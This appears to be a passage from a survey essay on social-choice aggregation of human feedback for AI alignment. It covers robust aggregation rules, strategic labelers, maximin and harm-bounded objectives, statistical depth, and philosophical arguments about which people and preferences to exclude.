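Counting victories doesn't measure how much each dispute matters to the people involved. Under the mean, the minority wins a dispute when the gap between its scores for the two outcomes is more than 7/3 times the majority's gap. This rarely happens when the groups are almost opposed, because their gaps are then nearly equal in size. A defender of the weighted sum could therefore accept 12.5% as the right answer, because the minority wins the disputes it cares about most. The trimmed mean raises the required ratio to 3. Under the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, the minority never wins, however large the ratio.

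The zeros depend on assuming that everyone in the majority wants the same thing. Feffer and colleagues make this assumption for simplicity and say that the problems don't just disappear when people within a group differ. But a divided majority leaves a minority some influence over a median, as in the example of the 80 people spread between 0 and 10.

### When both groups report strategically

The minority can lose its 26% if people misreport. Everyone's vector must have length 1, so nobody can exaggerate by writing larger numbers, but they can change the vector's direction. Feffer and colleagues prove that whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average point exactly towards the majority's true vector. In the right-angle example, the majority reports about (0.90, −0.43) instead of (1, 0). The average is then (0.63, 0), and the majority wins every dispute.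 The minority can't do better than reporting honestly, because any other report would turn the average further from what it wants.

They also prove that the majority wins every dispute in any equilibrium where neither group chooses its report at random. Such an equilibrium exists exactly when

$$\theta < \pi - \arcsin\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

where α is the minority's share. The limit is about 155 degrees for a minority of 30% and 125 degrees for one of 45%. Beyond it, the minority does better by pulling the average around the other side of the majority's vector. The majority then has a reason to change its report, and the two never settle.

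These results weaken the case for using the mean to protect minorities. If everyone is strategic and an equilibrium exists, the mean gives the minority no more than the coordinate-wise median does, and the developer also collects false reports. The model treats each group as a single player, but Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members don't need to collude if they know the group sizes and the direction of the average. Labelers who know neither may well report honestly, in which case the minority keeps its 26%.

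### Honest disagreement makes attacks easier

Disagreement among honest participants also reduces the share of attackers that a rule can withstand. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) proves this for systems in which many machines train one model together. Each machine has its own data and proposes an adjustment to the model, and a server combines the proposals. Some machines are attackers and may send anything. The aim is the model with the lowest average error on the honest machines' data.

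Let *g*ᵢ be the proposal of honest machine *i* and ḡ the average honest proposal. The theorem assumes that the average squared disagreement among the honest machines satisfies

$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_i \|g_i - \bar g\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\|\bar g\|^2$$

where *h* is the number of honest machines. *G* limits the disagreement that remains at the honest machines' best model, and *B* limits how quickly disagreement grows away from it. The breakdown point for any method is then at most

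$$\frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

The breakdown point is the usual one half when *B* is 0, a third when *B* is 1, and a sixth when *B* is 2. Even below the breakdown point, the unavoidable error grows with *B*. With 10 attackers among 100 machines, the lower bound on the error is twice as high when *B* is 2 as when *B* is 0.

The proof formalises the argument about the 20 people. One group of machines strongly favours a distant model. A second group of the same size strongly favours a model at zero, and the remaining machines weakly favour zero. If the second group are the attackers, the first is an honest minority with strong preferences, and the best model for the honest machines may lie close to the distant one. If the first group are the attackers, the best model is at zero. The server receives the same proposals in both cases, so any model it picks is wrong in at least one of them. The error can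 be large because the honest machines differ in how strongly they favour their models, as people do.

Allouah and colleagues also trained a classifier of handwritten digits with ten honest machines, each of which had seen only one digit. They tried a trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum, a rule that picks a proposal close to its neighbours. All four consistently failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the machines. The experiment doesn't measure *B* for a pool of labelers, but the same mathematics applies when labelers' comparisons produce conflicting updates to a shared reward model. A developer who relies on a breakdown point of one half may therefore have much less protection than expected.

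### Giving the most weight to the worst-off

A maximin objective takes the opposite approach and chooses the outcome that is best for whoever fares worst. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) proves a simple lemma about a change that takes one point from each member of a group that is already the worst-off and gives one point to everyone else. The change raises the average whenever the group is smaller than half the population, but maximin rules it out however small the group is.

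Maximin gives the same protection to a single person who reports extreme scores. Suppose 99 people score outcome A at 9 and outcome B at 6, on a scale from 0 to 10, and one more person gives A 0 and B 10. The averages are 8.9 and 6.0, but maximin picks B, because the lowest score for A is 0 and the lowest for B is 6. The bounded scale stops one person from overturning a clear result under the mean, but not under maximin. That person might be someone whom A would seriously harm, or someone who simply likes B.

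*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies maximin to groups of labelers instead of individuals. The method assigns each labeler to whichever of several reward models best explains their comparisons, refits each model to its labelers, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. While training the language model, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the model to raise that reward.

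They motivate it with a proof that a single reward model must fall short for any group with distinctive preferences, by an amount whose lower bound rises as the group's share falls. In an experiment with two groups of simulated users, they varied the groups' relative size and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices correctly:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
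|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Accuracy for the minority fell below chance even when that group was as large as one third. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained the language model Tulu2-7B and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the untrained version. With a single reward model and a ratio of 10 to 1, the trained model won 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. With MaxMin-RLHF, it won 57.5% and 60%, so the majority lost nothing in this test. But the test had only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the answers. One answer could also apparently satisfy both groups fairly well, which isn't possible when groups want incompatible things.

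How much the minority benefits also depends on how much data it supplies. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) finds that MaxMin-RLHF produces worse answers for the minority as the minority's share of the population falls. One likely reason is that a smaller group supplies fewer comparisons, so the method learns its preferences less accurately.

A lone extreme labeler has less influence when labelers are grouped, because they affect only their own group's reward model. But coordinated accounts can form their own group, which maximin protects as much as any other. Kleine Buening and colleagues also found that several methods, including MaxMin-RLHF, are open to manipulation.

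A welfare floor is a compromise between maximin and maximizing average welfare. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* tests one on the preferences of 2,387 annotators who compared language models' answers. Both the utilitarian optimum and ordinary RLHF harmed some annotators. A floor kept everyone's welfare at or above the chosen level, but average welfare dropped further as the floor rose. People could exploit a floor by claiming that ordinary answers harm them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests choosing the rule according to the question, giving more weight to the worst-off in judgments about harm and perhaps letting copyright holders veto the copying of their work. A veto gives one person complete control over a decision, so it requires proof of who holds the right.

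### Trimming within groups

A designer could apply a robust rule within each group and then average the groups' results, weighted by size. In the example with 80 scores of 5 and 20 scores of 100, the two medians are 5 and 100, and the weighted average is 24, the same as the ordinary mean. One person reporting a million no longer changes the result, and the minority keeps its full weight. In the two-group model with the groups at right angles, the minority again wins 26% of disputes.

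The designer has to know who belongs to which group. If 21 impostors join the group of 20, they control its median. If that median has a 20% weight in the overall result and the scale has no limits, they can move the result as far as they like. To control the median of all 100 people, they would need more than 100 new accounts. Verifying membership therefore matters more for smaller groups, which fewer impostors can control.

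Inferring the groups from people's reports doesn't solve this problem, because the reports are then the only evidence, and a block of coordinated attackers looks like one more minority. Verified groups protect only the minorities that the designer thought of. If a religious minority is spread evenly across all ages, for example, trimming within age groups removes as many of its reports as trimming the whole pool would.

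### Separate and personalized models

If the groups want different behaviour, the developer could also give up the single objective and train separate reward models. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a small simulation, in which 60 artificial raters made 971 comparisons of answers to 20 prompts. One group of 20 preferred short answers, another detailed ones, and the third technical and formal ones. Raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time. The researchers compared one reward model trained on all the data with three trained on clusters that an algorithm inferred from the raters' choices, and tested both approaches on a quarter of the raters.

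| Group | One reward model | Three reward models |
|---|---|---|
| First "minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Second "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points, and the best-served group became the worst-served. Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the first gap to the dominance of a majority, but all three groups had 20 members, so the simulation can't show the effect of group size. The single model was also less accurate overall than a coin toss, so some of the improvement may come from replacing a poor model, although conflicting preferences may have made it poor. The researchers used simple logistic regressions as reward models and didn't train a language model on them. They also didn't test a trimmed mean or a median, so their results support separating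 incompatible preferences but don't show how robust rules compare.

Personalization separates preferences down to the individual. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a single reward model serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of annotators want direct answers and 40% want caveats, a model trained on the average will suit the first group, and someone who is in the minority on several such questions is badly served on all of them. She cites improvements of 15% to 30% over models without personalization on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text generation. Personalization also removes much of the need for robust rules, since someone who reports an absurd preference for long answers affects only the answers they get.

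Gârbacea would personalize tone, length and format, take more care with value-laden topics, and apply the same rules to everyone on factual accuracy and anything that could harm other people. The Moral Machine's dilemmas fall into the last category, because a car owner's preferences would also determine what happens to pedestrians. She would settle the universal rules through transparent deliberation that people can contest. Someone must still combine conflicting views there, so the problem of minorities returns for the decisions that affect others most seriously. She also warns that a system with enough information to serve a person well could manipulate them or infer their politics or health from harmless-looking choices. She thinks safeguards can manage these risks, while refusing to personalize is certain to keep harming people outside the majority.

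Serving groups separately is also difficult in practice when groups overlap. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that it is easy when everyone belongs to exactly one group. Someone who belongs to several groups can still receive only one policy. Training a separate policy for every combination of groups would solve this, but ten groups could require up to 1,024 policies, each trained on a small fraction of the data.

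### Picking one person at random

Under random dictatorship, the system follows the preferences of one person drawn at random. Nobody gains by misreporting, because a report matters only if its sender is chosen. Feffer and colleagues note that this rule also solves the proportionality problem in their model. A 30% minority wins 30% of disputes on average, whatever the angle between the groups.

Gibbard thought that letting a randomly drawn person decide leaves too much to chance, and the economist Richard Zeckhauser doubted that one person's preferences should settle momentous social decisions. People may also be less willing to trust a stranger drawn by lot than someone they know. If the system draws only once, a 30% minority has a 30% chance of winning every dispute and a 70% chance of winning none. If it draws again for each decision, the minority wins about 30% of them, but the system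 may treat two identical cases differently. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* found that a version built into a single set of model parameters also actively harmed some of the 2,387 annotators.

Random dictatorship doesn't protect against extreme reports either. With 80 scores of 5 and 20 scores of 100, the expected result is 24, the same as the mean. If the 20 report 10,000 instead, the system has a one in five chance of adopting 10,000.

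## Which collective outcomes remain possible when people are excluded

Excluding someone can change the chosen outcome, and it changes which outcomes count as acceptable, Pareto-optimal or central. An outcome is acceptable if it leaves nobody below an agreed minimum. It is Pareto-optimal if no alternative is better for one person without being worse for another. It is central if it stays within the range of people's views even after several people drop out. A developer who excludes people to reach agreement has more acceptable outcomes to choose from, but usually fewer Pareto-optimal ones.

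### Acceptable and Pareto-optimal outcomes

Each person's minimum rules out some outcomes. Removing a person brings back the outcomes that only they ruled out, so the set of acceptable outcomes grows or stays the same.

Excluding people can shrink the set of Pareto-optimal outcomes. Suppose three people's ideal points form a triangle, and everyone wants the result as close to their own ideal as possible. Every point in the triangle is Pareto-optimal, because any move from it increases the distance to at least one corner. Points outside the triangle are not Pareto-optimal, because the nearest point of the triangle is closer to all three corners. Excluding one person reduces the set to the edge between the other two people's ideals, and excluding two reduces it to the remaining person's ideal.

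Excluding people can change who wins and who loses, but it can't add outcomes to the Pareto-optimal set if preferences are strict, meaning that nobody is indifferent between two different outcomes. Suppose an outcome is Pareto-optimal for the people who remain, but an alternative is at least as good for everyone in the original group and better for someone. Everyone who remains would have to be indifferent between the two, which strict preferences rule out.

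Ties remove this protection. *Simple Problems* (Hamada, 2017) gives an example that we can read as two people choosing a number from 0 to 1. One doesn't care which number they get and the other wants it as low as possible, so the only Pareto-optimal outcome is 0. If the developer excludes the person who cares, every number in the range becomes Pareto-optimal, and the developer might pick 1, which hurts the excluded person and helps nobody. A developer who excludes people for good reasons could still use their preferences to break ties.

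The effect of excluding people depends on who they are as well as how many. *On the Relationship Between the Value Function and the Efficient Frontier* (2023) notes that the Pareto-optimal set stays the same when an objective that is a non-negative mix of the others is added, or when a duplicate is removed. Dropping a person whose preference vector is such a mix of other people's therefore doesn't change the set. In the triangle, a fourth person with an ideal point in the interior could leave without changing it. Trimming is more likely to change the set because it removes people at the extremes, who are more likely to be the corners.

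A large pool has some protection against the loss of any one member. *On the hierarchical structure of Pareto critical sets* (2018) studies outcomes that no small change can improve for everyone at once. Its results imply that if an outcome with ten adjustable features meets this condition for the whole pool, it also meets it for some group of at most 11 members. Excluding one person therefore disqualifies the outcome only if every such group includes that person. Excluding a whole bloc at one extreme can disqualify many more outcomes.

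### One vector for each model

An AI system makes many choices, so its developers need to know what all of them add up to for each person. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz and colleagues summarise a model's choices in one vector, its impact. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. For every choice between two options, let α be the difference between the options' features and *p* the probability that the model picks the first option. The impact is

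$$\psi = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

where the average covers all the choices the model will face in use. A person's welfare is the sum of each entry of ψ multiplied by that person's weight for the feature. Zero means that they do as well as they would if the model chose at random.

Suppose a chatbot chooses between two answers that differ only by four units of formality in half of cases, and only by four units of detail in the other half. If it always picks the more formal answer, it gains two units over random choice in half the cases, so the first entry of its impact is 1. If it always picks the less formal answer, the entry is −1. The second entry works the same way for detail, so the possible impacts fill a square from −1 to 1 on each axis.

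For any finite list of choices, the possible impacts form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. It is symmetric around zero because a model that reverses every choice has the opposite impact. Models in the interior choose with intermediate probabilities, while models at the corners always pick the same option in each choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that each interior point corresponds to exactly one setting of the model's weights, apart from differences that never affect a choice. Designers can therefore choose an impact and then find a model that has it.

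Welfare is linear in the impact, so total welfare is highest at a corner (if two corners tie, the points between them do equally well). Which corner is best depends only on the direction of the summed preference vector. On the square, (1, 1) is best for any sum with two positive entries, such as (0.1, 3) or (500, 500). Excluding someone changes the best impact only if it turns the sum far enough to make another corner best. A real system faces many kinds of choice, so its polytope has many more corners, and smaller turns can change which one is best.

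### Nine people against one

Suppose nine people have the preference vector (1, 1), meaning they want more formality and detail, while a tenth has (−1, −1) and wants less of both. The outcome (1, 1) gives each of the nine a welfare of 2 and the tenth a welfare of −2.

| | With the tenth person | Without the tenth person |
|---|---|---|
| Impacts from which nobody loses | The diagonal from (−1, 1) to (1, −1) | Half the square |
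| Pareto-optimal impacts | The whole square | Only (1, 1) |
| Highest total welfare | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Highest total welfare if nobody may lose | Any point on the diagonal | (1, 1) |

Suppose nine people have the same preferences and a tenth has exactly the opposite ones, so any gain for each of the nine is an equal loss for the tenth. If nobody may lose, everyone gets zero. If the tenth person is excluded, the nine can get 2 each, while the tenth loses 2. Excluding the tenth also shrinks the Pareto-optimal set from the whole square of possible outcomes to one corner, because the remaining nine agree about everything.

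The plain sum picks (1, 1) with or without the tenth person, because the summed vector is (8, 8) with all ten people and (9, 9) without the tenth. Excluding the tenth person therefore doesn't change the outcome under the sum, though it matters a great deal under a rule that protects everyone. Trimming prevents the kind of influence the tenth person would have by reporting (−10, −10), which would make the total (−1, −1) and cause the system to do the opposite of what nine people want.

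### Limits on harm

In the impact space, each person's welfare floor (the minimum they must get) is a straight cut that removes part of the polytope. Wojtowicz and colleagues use the term harm-bounded alignment for making these cuts and then choosing the impact with the highest total welfare from what is left. A floor of zero means nobody does worse than under random choice. A designer could also promise that nobody loses more than, for example, 5% of the best welfare they could get, or set the floor at the maximin value, the highest level the system can guarantee to everyone.

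The nine and the tenth show what a floor costs:

| Floor | Each of the nine | The tenth person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 4 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 8 |
| −2 | 2 | −2 | 16 |

The tenth person's best possible welfare is 2, so the 5% rule would set their floor at −0.1 and give 0.1 to each of the nine.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the harm-bounded result also maximises a weighted sum of welfare, in which people whose floor is binding get extra weight. Here the tenth person gets 8 extra units of weight on top of their original 1, so they count as nine people, which is just enough to balance the others. The extra weight also equals the gain in total welfare from lowering the floor by one unit, which is 8. Harsanyi's theorem requires weights that stay fixed from one outcome to the next. These weights instead depend on everybody's preferences and on which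 impacts are possible, and the extra weight disappears if the tenth person leaves.

There are less demanding rules than a floor of zero. A "public-spirited" rule assumes that people will accept a loss if the average gain is large enough. It uses a parameter γ between 0 and 1 and requires that

$$(1-\gamma)\times\text{own loss} \;\le\; \gamma\times\text{average gain}$$

At (1, 1), the tenth person loses 2 and the average gain across all ten people is 1.6. The rule allows this impact if γ is at least 5/9, and otherwise allows no gain for the other nine. The designer has to decide how much public spirit to expect, and the person who loses may disagree.

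Another rule limits how much everyone else can lose to accommodate one person. It reduces that person's weight relative to other people's without excluding them. A developer who worries about a few very demanding participants could try this before excluding them.

### What four data sets show

Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted preference vectors to people's choices in four areas: allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, the Moral Machine's accidents, and answers from language models. For the language-model answers, they used 15 features and the Community Alignment data set, which has more than 3,000 annotators. They kept the 2,387 who had given at least 20 responses.

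In Community Alignment, a small number of annotators whose floors were binding caused most of the loss in average welfare. When floors limited each person's loss to 5% of their own best case, a small group of annotators accounted for almost all of the effect of participation on others. Wojtowicz and colleagues write that including such a person makes every other member of the population much worse off. This is true of the nine and the tenth, but it can't hold for all populations, because somebody with the same preferences as the protected person gains from the protection. Even so, the finding shows why exclusion is tempting, since removing the handful of people a strict floor was meant to protect can make the average look much better.

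How often a floor causes this conflict depends on what people disagree about. In the kidney and food data, most people agreed on whether a feature was good or bad but disagreed about how much it mattered, so many impacts should benefit nearly everyone. In the Moral Machine and Community Alignment data, people often disagreed about whether a feature was good or bad.

Each person's effect on the others is difficult to measure. In a separate check, the researchers split each person's choices into two random halves and used each half to estimate how much every person's participation affected everyone else. They also tested how well the fitted preference vectors predicted choices they hadn't used for fitting.

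| Data set | Average majority on a choice | Correlation between the two halves | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 83% | 0.90 | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment | 80% | 0.39 | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 76% | 0.46 | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 70.5% | 0.08 | 60.1% |

On the Moral Machine data, the two halves produced almost unrelated estimates of who affects whom. A developer who excluded people based on these estimates would be excluding them largely at random. The floors have the same weakness because they are measured with each person's fitted vector. If that vector mispredicts a quarter of a person's choices, the system may harm that person while appearing to respect their floor.

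The assumption that utility is a weighted sum seems less of a problem. Adding squared features clearly improved predictions only on the kidney data. When the researchers treated the richer utilities as the true ones, using the simpler ones instead reduced total welfare by at most 4% on any data set. A larger worry, which they acknowledge, is that the chosen features may omit something people care about, in which case no floor could protect that interest.

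### Half-space depth

A robust rule usually works with people's reports and may have no information about floors or impacts. It limits attackers' influence by keeping the result near the middle of the profile. Half-space depth measures how close a point is to the middle. A point's depth is the smallest number of reports that can lie on one side of a straight cut through it (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), including any reports on the cut itself.

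According to *Private Center Points and Learning of Halfspaces* (2019), a point's depth is also the smallest number of people whose removal would leave it outside the range of the remaining people's views. If at most *f* people are attackers, a point with depth greater than *f* must lie within the range of the honest people's views, whoever the attackers are.

For single scores, this middle runs from the (*f* + 1)th lowest report to the (*f* + 1)th highest. Suppose again that 80 people score an outcome 5 and 20 people score it 100. When *f* is 19, every value from 5 to 100 remains possible no matter which 19 people are excluded. If the designer raises *f* to 20, only 5 remains possible, which rules out any compromise between the two scores.

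If each person wants the result to be as close as possible to their own vector, the Pareto-optimal outcomes are exactly the points within the range of people's views, as with the triangle. A point with a depth of more than *f* therefore remains Pareto-optimal for the people who are left, no matter which *f* people are excluded.

Removing one person changes the depth of any point by at most one. If the designer keeps the same *f*, as when dropping an honest person as a precaution, the central set of possible results can only shrink or stay the same. If the designer removes a known attacker and lowers *f* by one, the set can only grow or stay the same.

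The depth of the zero vector among people's preference vectors in the impact space is the smallest number of people a developer would have to exclude before some impact made all the others better off than random choice. For the nine and the tenth, this number is one. If it is 300 in a pool of 1,000, a floor of zero is unrealistic, and that can't plausibly be blamed on a few unreasonable people.

### How many people can be dropped

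With many features, the middle of a profile may be empty. Consider three people whose views form a triangle. Dropping one person leaves an edge, and the three edges have no point in common, so no result stays within the range of views whichever person is dropped. Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, study the same problem for networks of computers, some of which may send false data. They prove that with *n* participants and *d* dimensions, a suitable point always exists if

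$$n \ge (d+1)f + 1$$

The proof uses a theorem by the mathematician Helge Tverberg. When the condition holds, we can divide the participants into *f* + 1 groups whose ranges of views all share at least one point. Dropping *f* people affects at most *f* groups, so at least one group remains complete. The shared point lies within that group's range and therefore within the range of everyone who is left. With seven people and two features, for example, there are three groups, and the shared point stays within the range of the remaining five people whichever two are dropped.

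This condition can't be relaxed for arbitrary profiles. The underlying result is the centerpoint theorem, which *Upper bounds for centerlines* (2011) traces to Richard Rado in 1947. Under this theorem, some point always has a depth of at least *n*/(*d* + 1). A greater depth isn't possible in general. If equal clusters of people are at the *d* + 1 corners of a triangle, or its counterpart in more dimensions, then for any point, some cut leaves at most one cluster on the point's side.

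For a pool of 1,000 people, the largest number that can always be dropped falls quickly as features are added:

| Features | Largest guaranteed *f* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 499 |
| 2 | 333 |
| 10 | 90 |
| 15 | 62 |
| 100 | 9 |
| 999 or more | 0 |

A modern reward model has far more than 999 adjustable weights, so the guarantee is useful only when the developer first reduces preferences to a short list of features. The method Vaidya and Garg describe is also hard to compute because it requires considering every way of dropping *f* people, and there are about 10¹³⁰ ways to drop 90 people from 1,000.

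The geometric median limits how far attackers can move the result, in any number of dimensions, as long as they make up less than half the pool. But even a small shift can put the result outside the range of honest views. Suppose 50 honest people report (−1, 0), 50 report (1, 0) and ten attackers report (0, 5). The geometric median is about (0, 0.10), although no honest person cares about the second feature. On the square, a system with this objective would push the second feature to its maximum, just as it would if the objective were (0, 100), because only the objective's direction matters. Any point with a depth of more than ten gives the second feature zero weight.

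In the impact space, an objective that stays within the honest range is a weighted average of honest people's preference vectors. If an impact maximises this objective, no other possible impact is better for all of those people. The weights may still be unfair, since a minority smaller than *f* may get no weight at all.

### The 64% majority

The centerpoint theorem's guarantee holds even for the worst possible profile of preferences. Real populations may have a central point with much greater depth, and a result from voting theory shows how large the difference could be.

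With a single issue and single-peaked preferences, the median voter's favourite outcome beats any alternative in a majority vote. With more issues, every outcome may lose a majority vote to some other outcome. *On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) showed that requiring a larger majority can solve this problem if people's attitudes are similar enough. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) extended the result to a wider range of preferences and distributions. Under its conditions, no alternative can defeat the mean voter's favourite if a change requires a 64% majority, however many issues there are.

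The conditions concern both individual preferences and their distribution. In the simplest case, each voter prefers outcomes closer to their own ideal, and the density of ideals is log-concave, meaning its logarithm never curves upwards. Normal distributions and uniform distributions over a convex region meet this condition. A population split into separate camps doesn't, because the density falls between the camps and then rises again.

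We can restate the theorem in terms of depth. When voters prefer the closer of two outcomes, a straight cut separates those who prefer one from those who prefer the other. If the density of voters is log-concave, every cut through the mean leaves at least 1/*e* of the population, about 37%, on each side, so at most 63% can prefer any alternative to the mean.

*Regression Depth and Center Points* proves the centerpoint bound for any distribution, but with ten features the bound guarantees a depth of only 1/11, or about 9%. To be sure that some outcome is stable, we may therefore have to require the consent of more than 91% of voters for any change. For example, if voters form eleven equal camps around a middle point, a small step from that point away from one camp can bring the result closer to the other ten.

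The 64% theorem supports using the ordinary mean, which isn't robust because a single extreme report can move it without limit, but it assumes that such reports don't occur. The theorem doesn't apply to the example with 80 scores of 5 and 20 of 100, because the density has two separate peaks. The mean there is 24, and 80% of people would vote to lower it.

A developer could exclude people until the remaining profile has a single peak. The theorem would then cover the remaining people, but the excluded people might still make up most of a majority that opposes the result. Suppose three camps hold 34%, 33% and 33% of the population, and their ideals form an equilateral triangle. If the developer excludes the two smaller camps as outliers, everyone who remains supports the largest camp's ideal, but 66% of the original population would prefer the point halfway between the two smaller camps' ideals.

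## Arguments about who may be excluded

Theorems about majorities or statistical depth cannot justify a developer's decision to exclude two of three camps so that the remaining people agree. Philosophers, economists and legal scholars have long argued about whose preferences should count in a collective decision. Most had laws in mind, but their arguments concern the preferences themselves, so many also apply to the objective of an AI system.

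### Two people and three ways to limit them

Suppose 100 people help set a chatbot's objective. One, Victor, wants it to give members of an ethnic minority bad medical advice so that they suffer. Another, Ruth, belongs to a small religious community that never writes God's name in full, and she objects strongly when the chatbot does. The other 98 haven't thought about either issue and give both a weight of zero.

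The developer could remove Victor from the pool, which would also discard his opinion on how long answers should be. They could instead remove only his preference for harming the minority, or cap everyone's influence equally. If Victor gives harm a weight of 10 and brevity a weight of 2, and the cap is 3, his wish for harm still counts for 3.

Each of these needs its own justification. Removing Victor denies him a say even on matters where nobody has a complaint against him. Removing one of his preferences requires a judgment that it is the wrong kind of preference. Capping influence requires no judgment about anyone, but a thousand people like Victor would still have a thousand times his influence. Trimming also discards a preference, but on the basis of where it falls among the other reports, regardless of its content.

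### One real person, one voice

The least controversial reason for discarding a report is that it doesn't come from a separate person. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, by Conitzer and colleagues, discusses false-name-proofness, which means that nobody can benefit by taking part under several accounts. If Victor has 20 accounts, deleting 19 of them still leaves him with one voice, the same as everyone else.

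The harder question is who belongs in the pool. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone the system will affect, and suggest that other people may need to speak for small children and animals. If developers can't ask everybody, they could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Developers have instead often recruited evaluators through crowdwork services such as Mechanical Turk. That leaves out almost everyone affected before anyone applies an aggregation rule, although nobody has judged those people unfit. A later survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), describes alignment as a search for fair principles for including people's diverse values. On that view, developers need to justify how they recruit people as much as how they trim responses.

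### Competence, consistency and sincerity

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, Harsanyi would count only people's true preferences, which he distinguishes from the preferences they show in their behaviour. True preferences are those people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a suitable state of mind. A labeler who prefers an answer because of a false claim in it would count as preferring the answer they would choose if they knew the claim was false. This corrects the labeler's preference without excluding the labeler, and Harsanyi insists that a person's own preferences must remain the final test of what is good for them.

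Inconsistency isn't a good reason to remove someone either. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No set of scores fits these choices, but we could still help this person by offering all three at once, or at least by making sure the pizza isn't poisoned. Inconsistency can also come from taking a question seriously. Conitzer and colleagues cite research in which people became indecisive about allocating kidneys because the choice was moral. They also warn that someone with the power to correct other people's preferences could use it to remove inconvenient feedback.

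Giving experienced evaluators more weight is easier to defend for questions of fact than of taste. It always violates anonymity, the requirement that the result not depend on who cast which ballot.

Victor passes these tests. He may know exactly what bad medical advice does to people and consistently want it. Ruth should pass too, although a developer who thinks her religion is false might claim that she would drop her objection if she were fully informed. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, the legal scholar Chang (2000) quotes an economist's remark that no economist estimating the demand for fish had ever proposed leaving out Catholics who ate it out of religious duty.

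Victor and Ruth are also sincere. A sincerity test can identify people who exaggerate or vote for an outside purpose, but a sincere wish to hurt people is no better than a tactical one.

### Preferences for harming others

Chang describes two cases that show why the content of a preference might matter. Amartya Sen compared two societies, each with two people. In one, the government gives some of the richer person's wealth to the poorer person. In the other, it lets the poorer person torture the richer one for pleasure. If the utilities are the same in both, a rule that uses only utilities must rank the two societies equally. Bernard Williams imagined a majority that can't bear the presence of a small minority, and noted that a utilitarian calculation might favour removing the minority.

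In the second case, suppose removal lowers the utility of each of ten people by 1,000 units and raises that of each member of the majority by 1 unit. Removal then increases total utility if the majority has more than 10,000 members. Robust rules make this worse because they limit the influence of extreme reports, which here come from the victims. If a cap limits every gain or loss to 100 units, a majority of just over 1,000 is enough. If the rule uses the median, a majority of 11 is enough.

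The philosopher R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism by arguing that no real Nazi's desires were intense enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. Chang answers that even ordinary hatred can outweigh it if there are enough haters for each victim. Giving hatred less weight doesn't solve the problem, since counting it at a tenth of its strength only raises the number of haters needed per victim from 10,000 to 100,000. Chang concludes that hateful preferences must have no weight.

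Harsanyi would exclude clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they are a person's true preferences. In his view, utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards other people, and goodwill towards Victor can't oblige anyone to help him hurt a third person. Victor remains a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality", so his preference about brevity still counts even though his preference about harming the minority is excluded. Ruth's objection also counts, because it contains no ill will.

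Antisocial preferences are hard to recognise. Harsanyi admits in a footnote that the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who wanted to disregard all illegitimate interests, gave no clear test for them. Harsanyi leaves the problem for another occasion. Envy and resentment are especially hard to judge. A poor tenant who resents a landlord's privileges may have a fair complaint, which a developer would exclude by treating it as envy. Comparisons also record which answer a labeler chose but not why. These are good reasons to limit the exclusion to clear cases, such as Victor's.

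### Preferences about how other people live

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a wider boundary and would count only personal preferences, not external ones. As Chang explains, a personal preference concerns one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, while an external preference concerns what other people get. A white applicant might want a law school to exclude black students because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises them, which is an external one. Dworkin's test excludes the second preference but still counts the first, so a designer needs some other protection against discrimination that benefits the majority.

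Dworkin called counting external preferences a form of double counting, because a person's chances would then depend on how much others respect them as well as on competing claims to the same goods. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring such preferences undercounts the people who hold them. Dworkin later explained that he had meant "double counting" as a summary of his argument rather than the argument itself.

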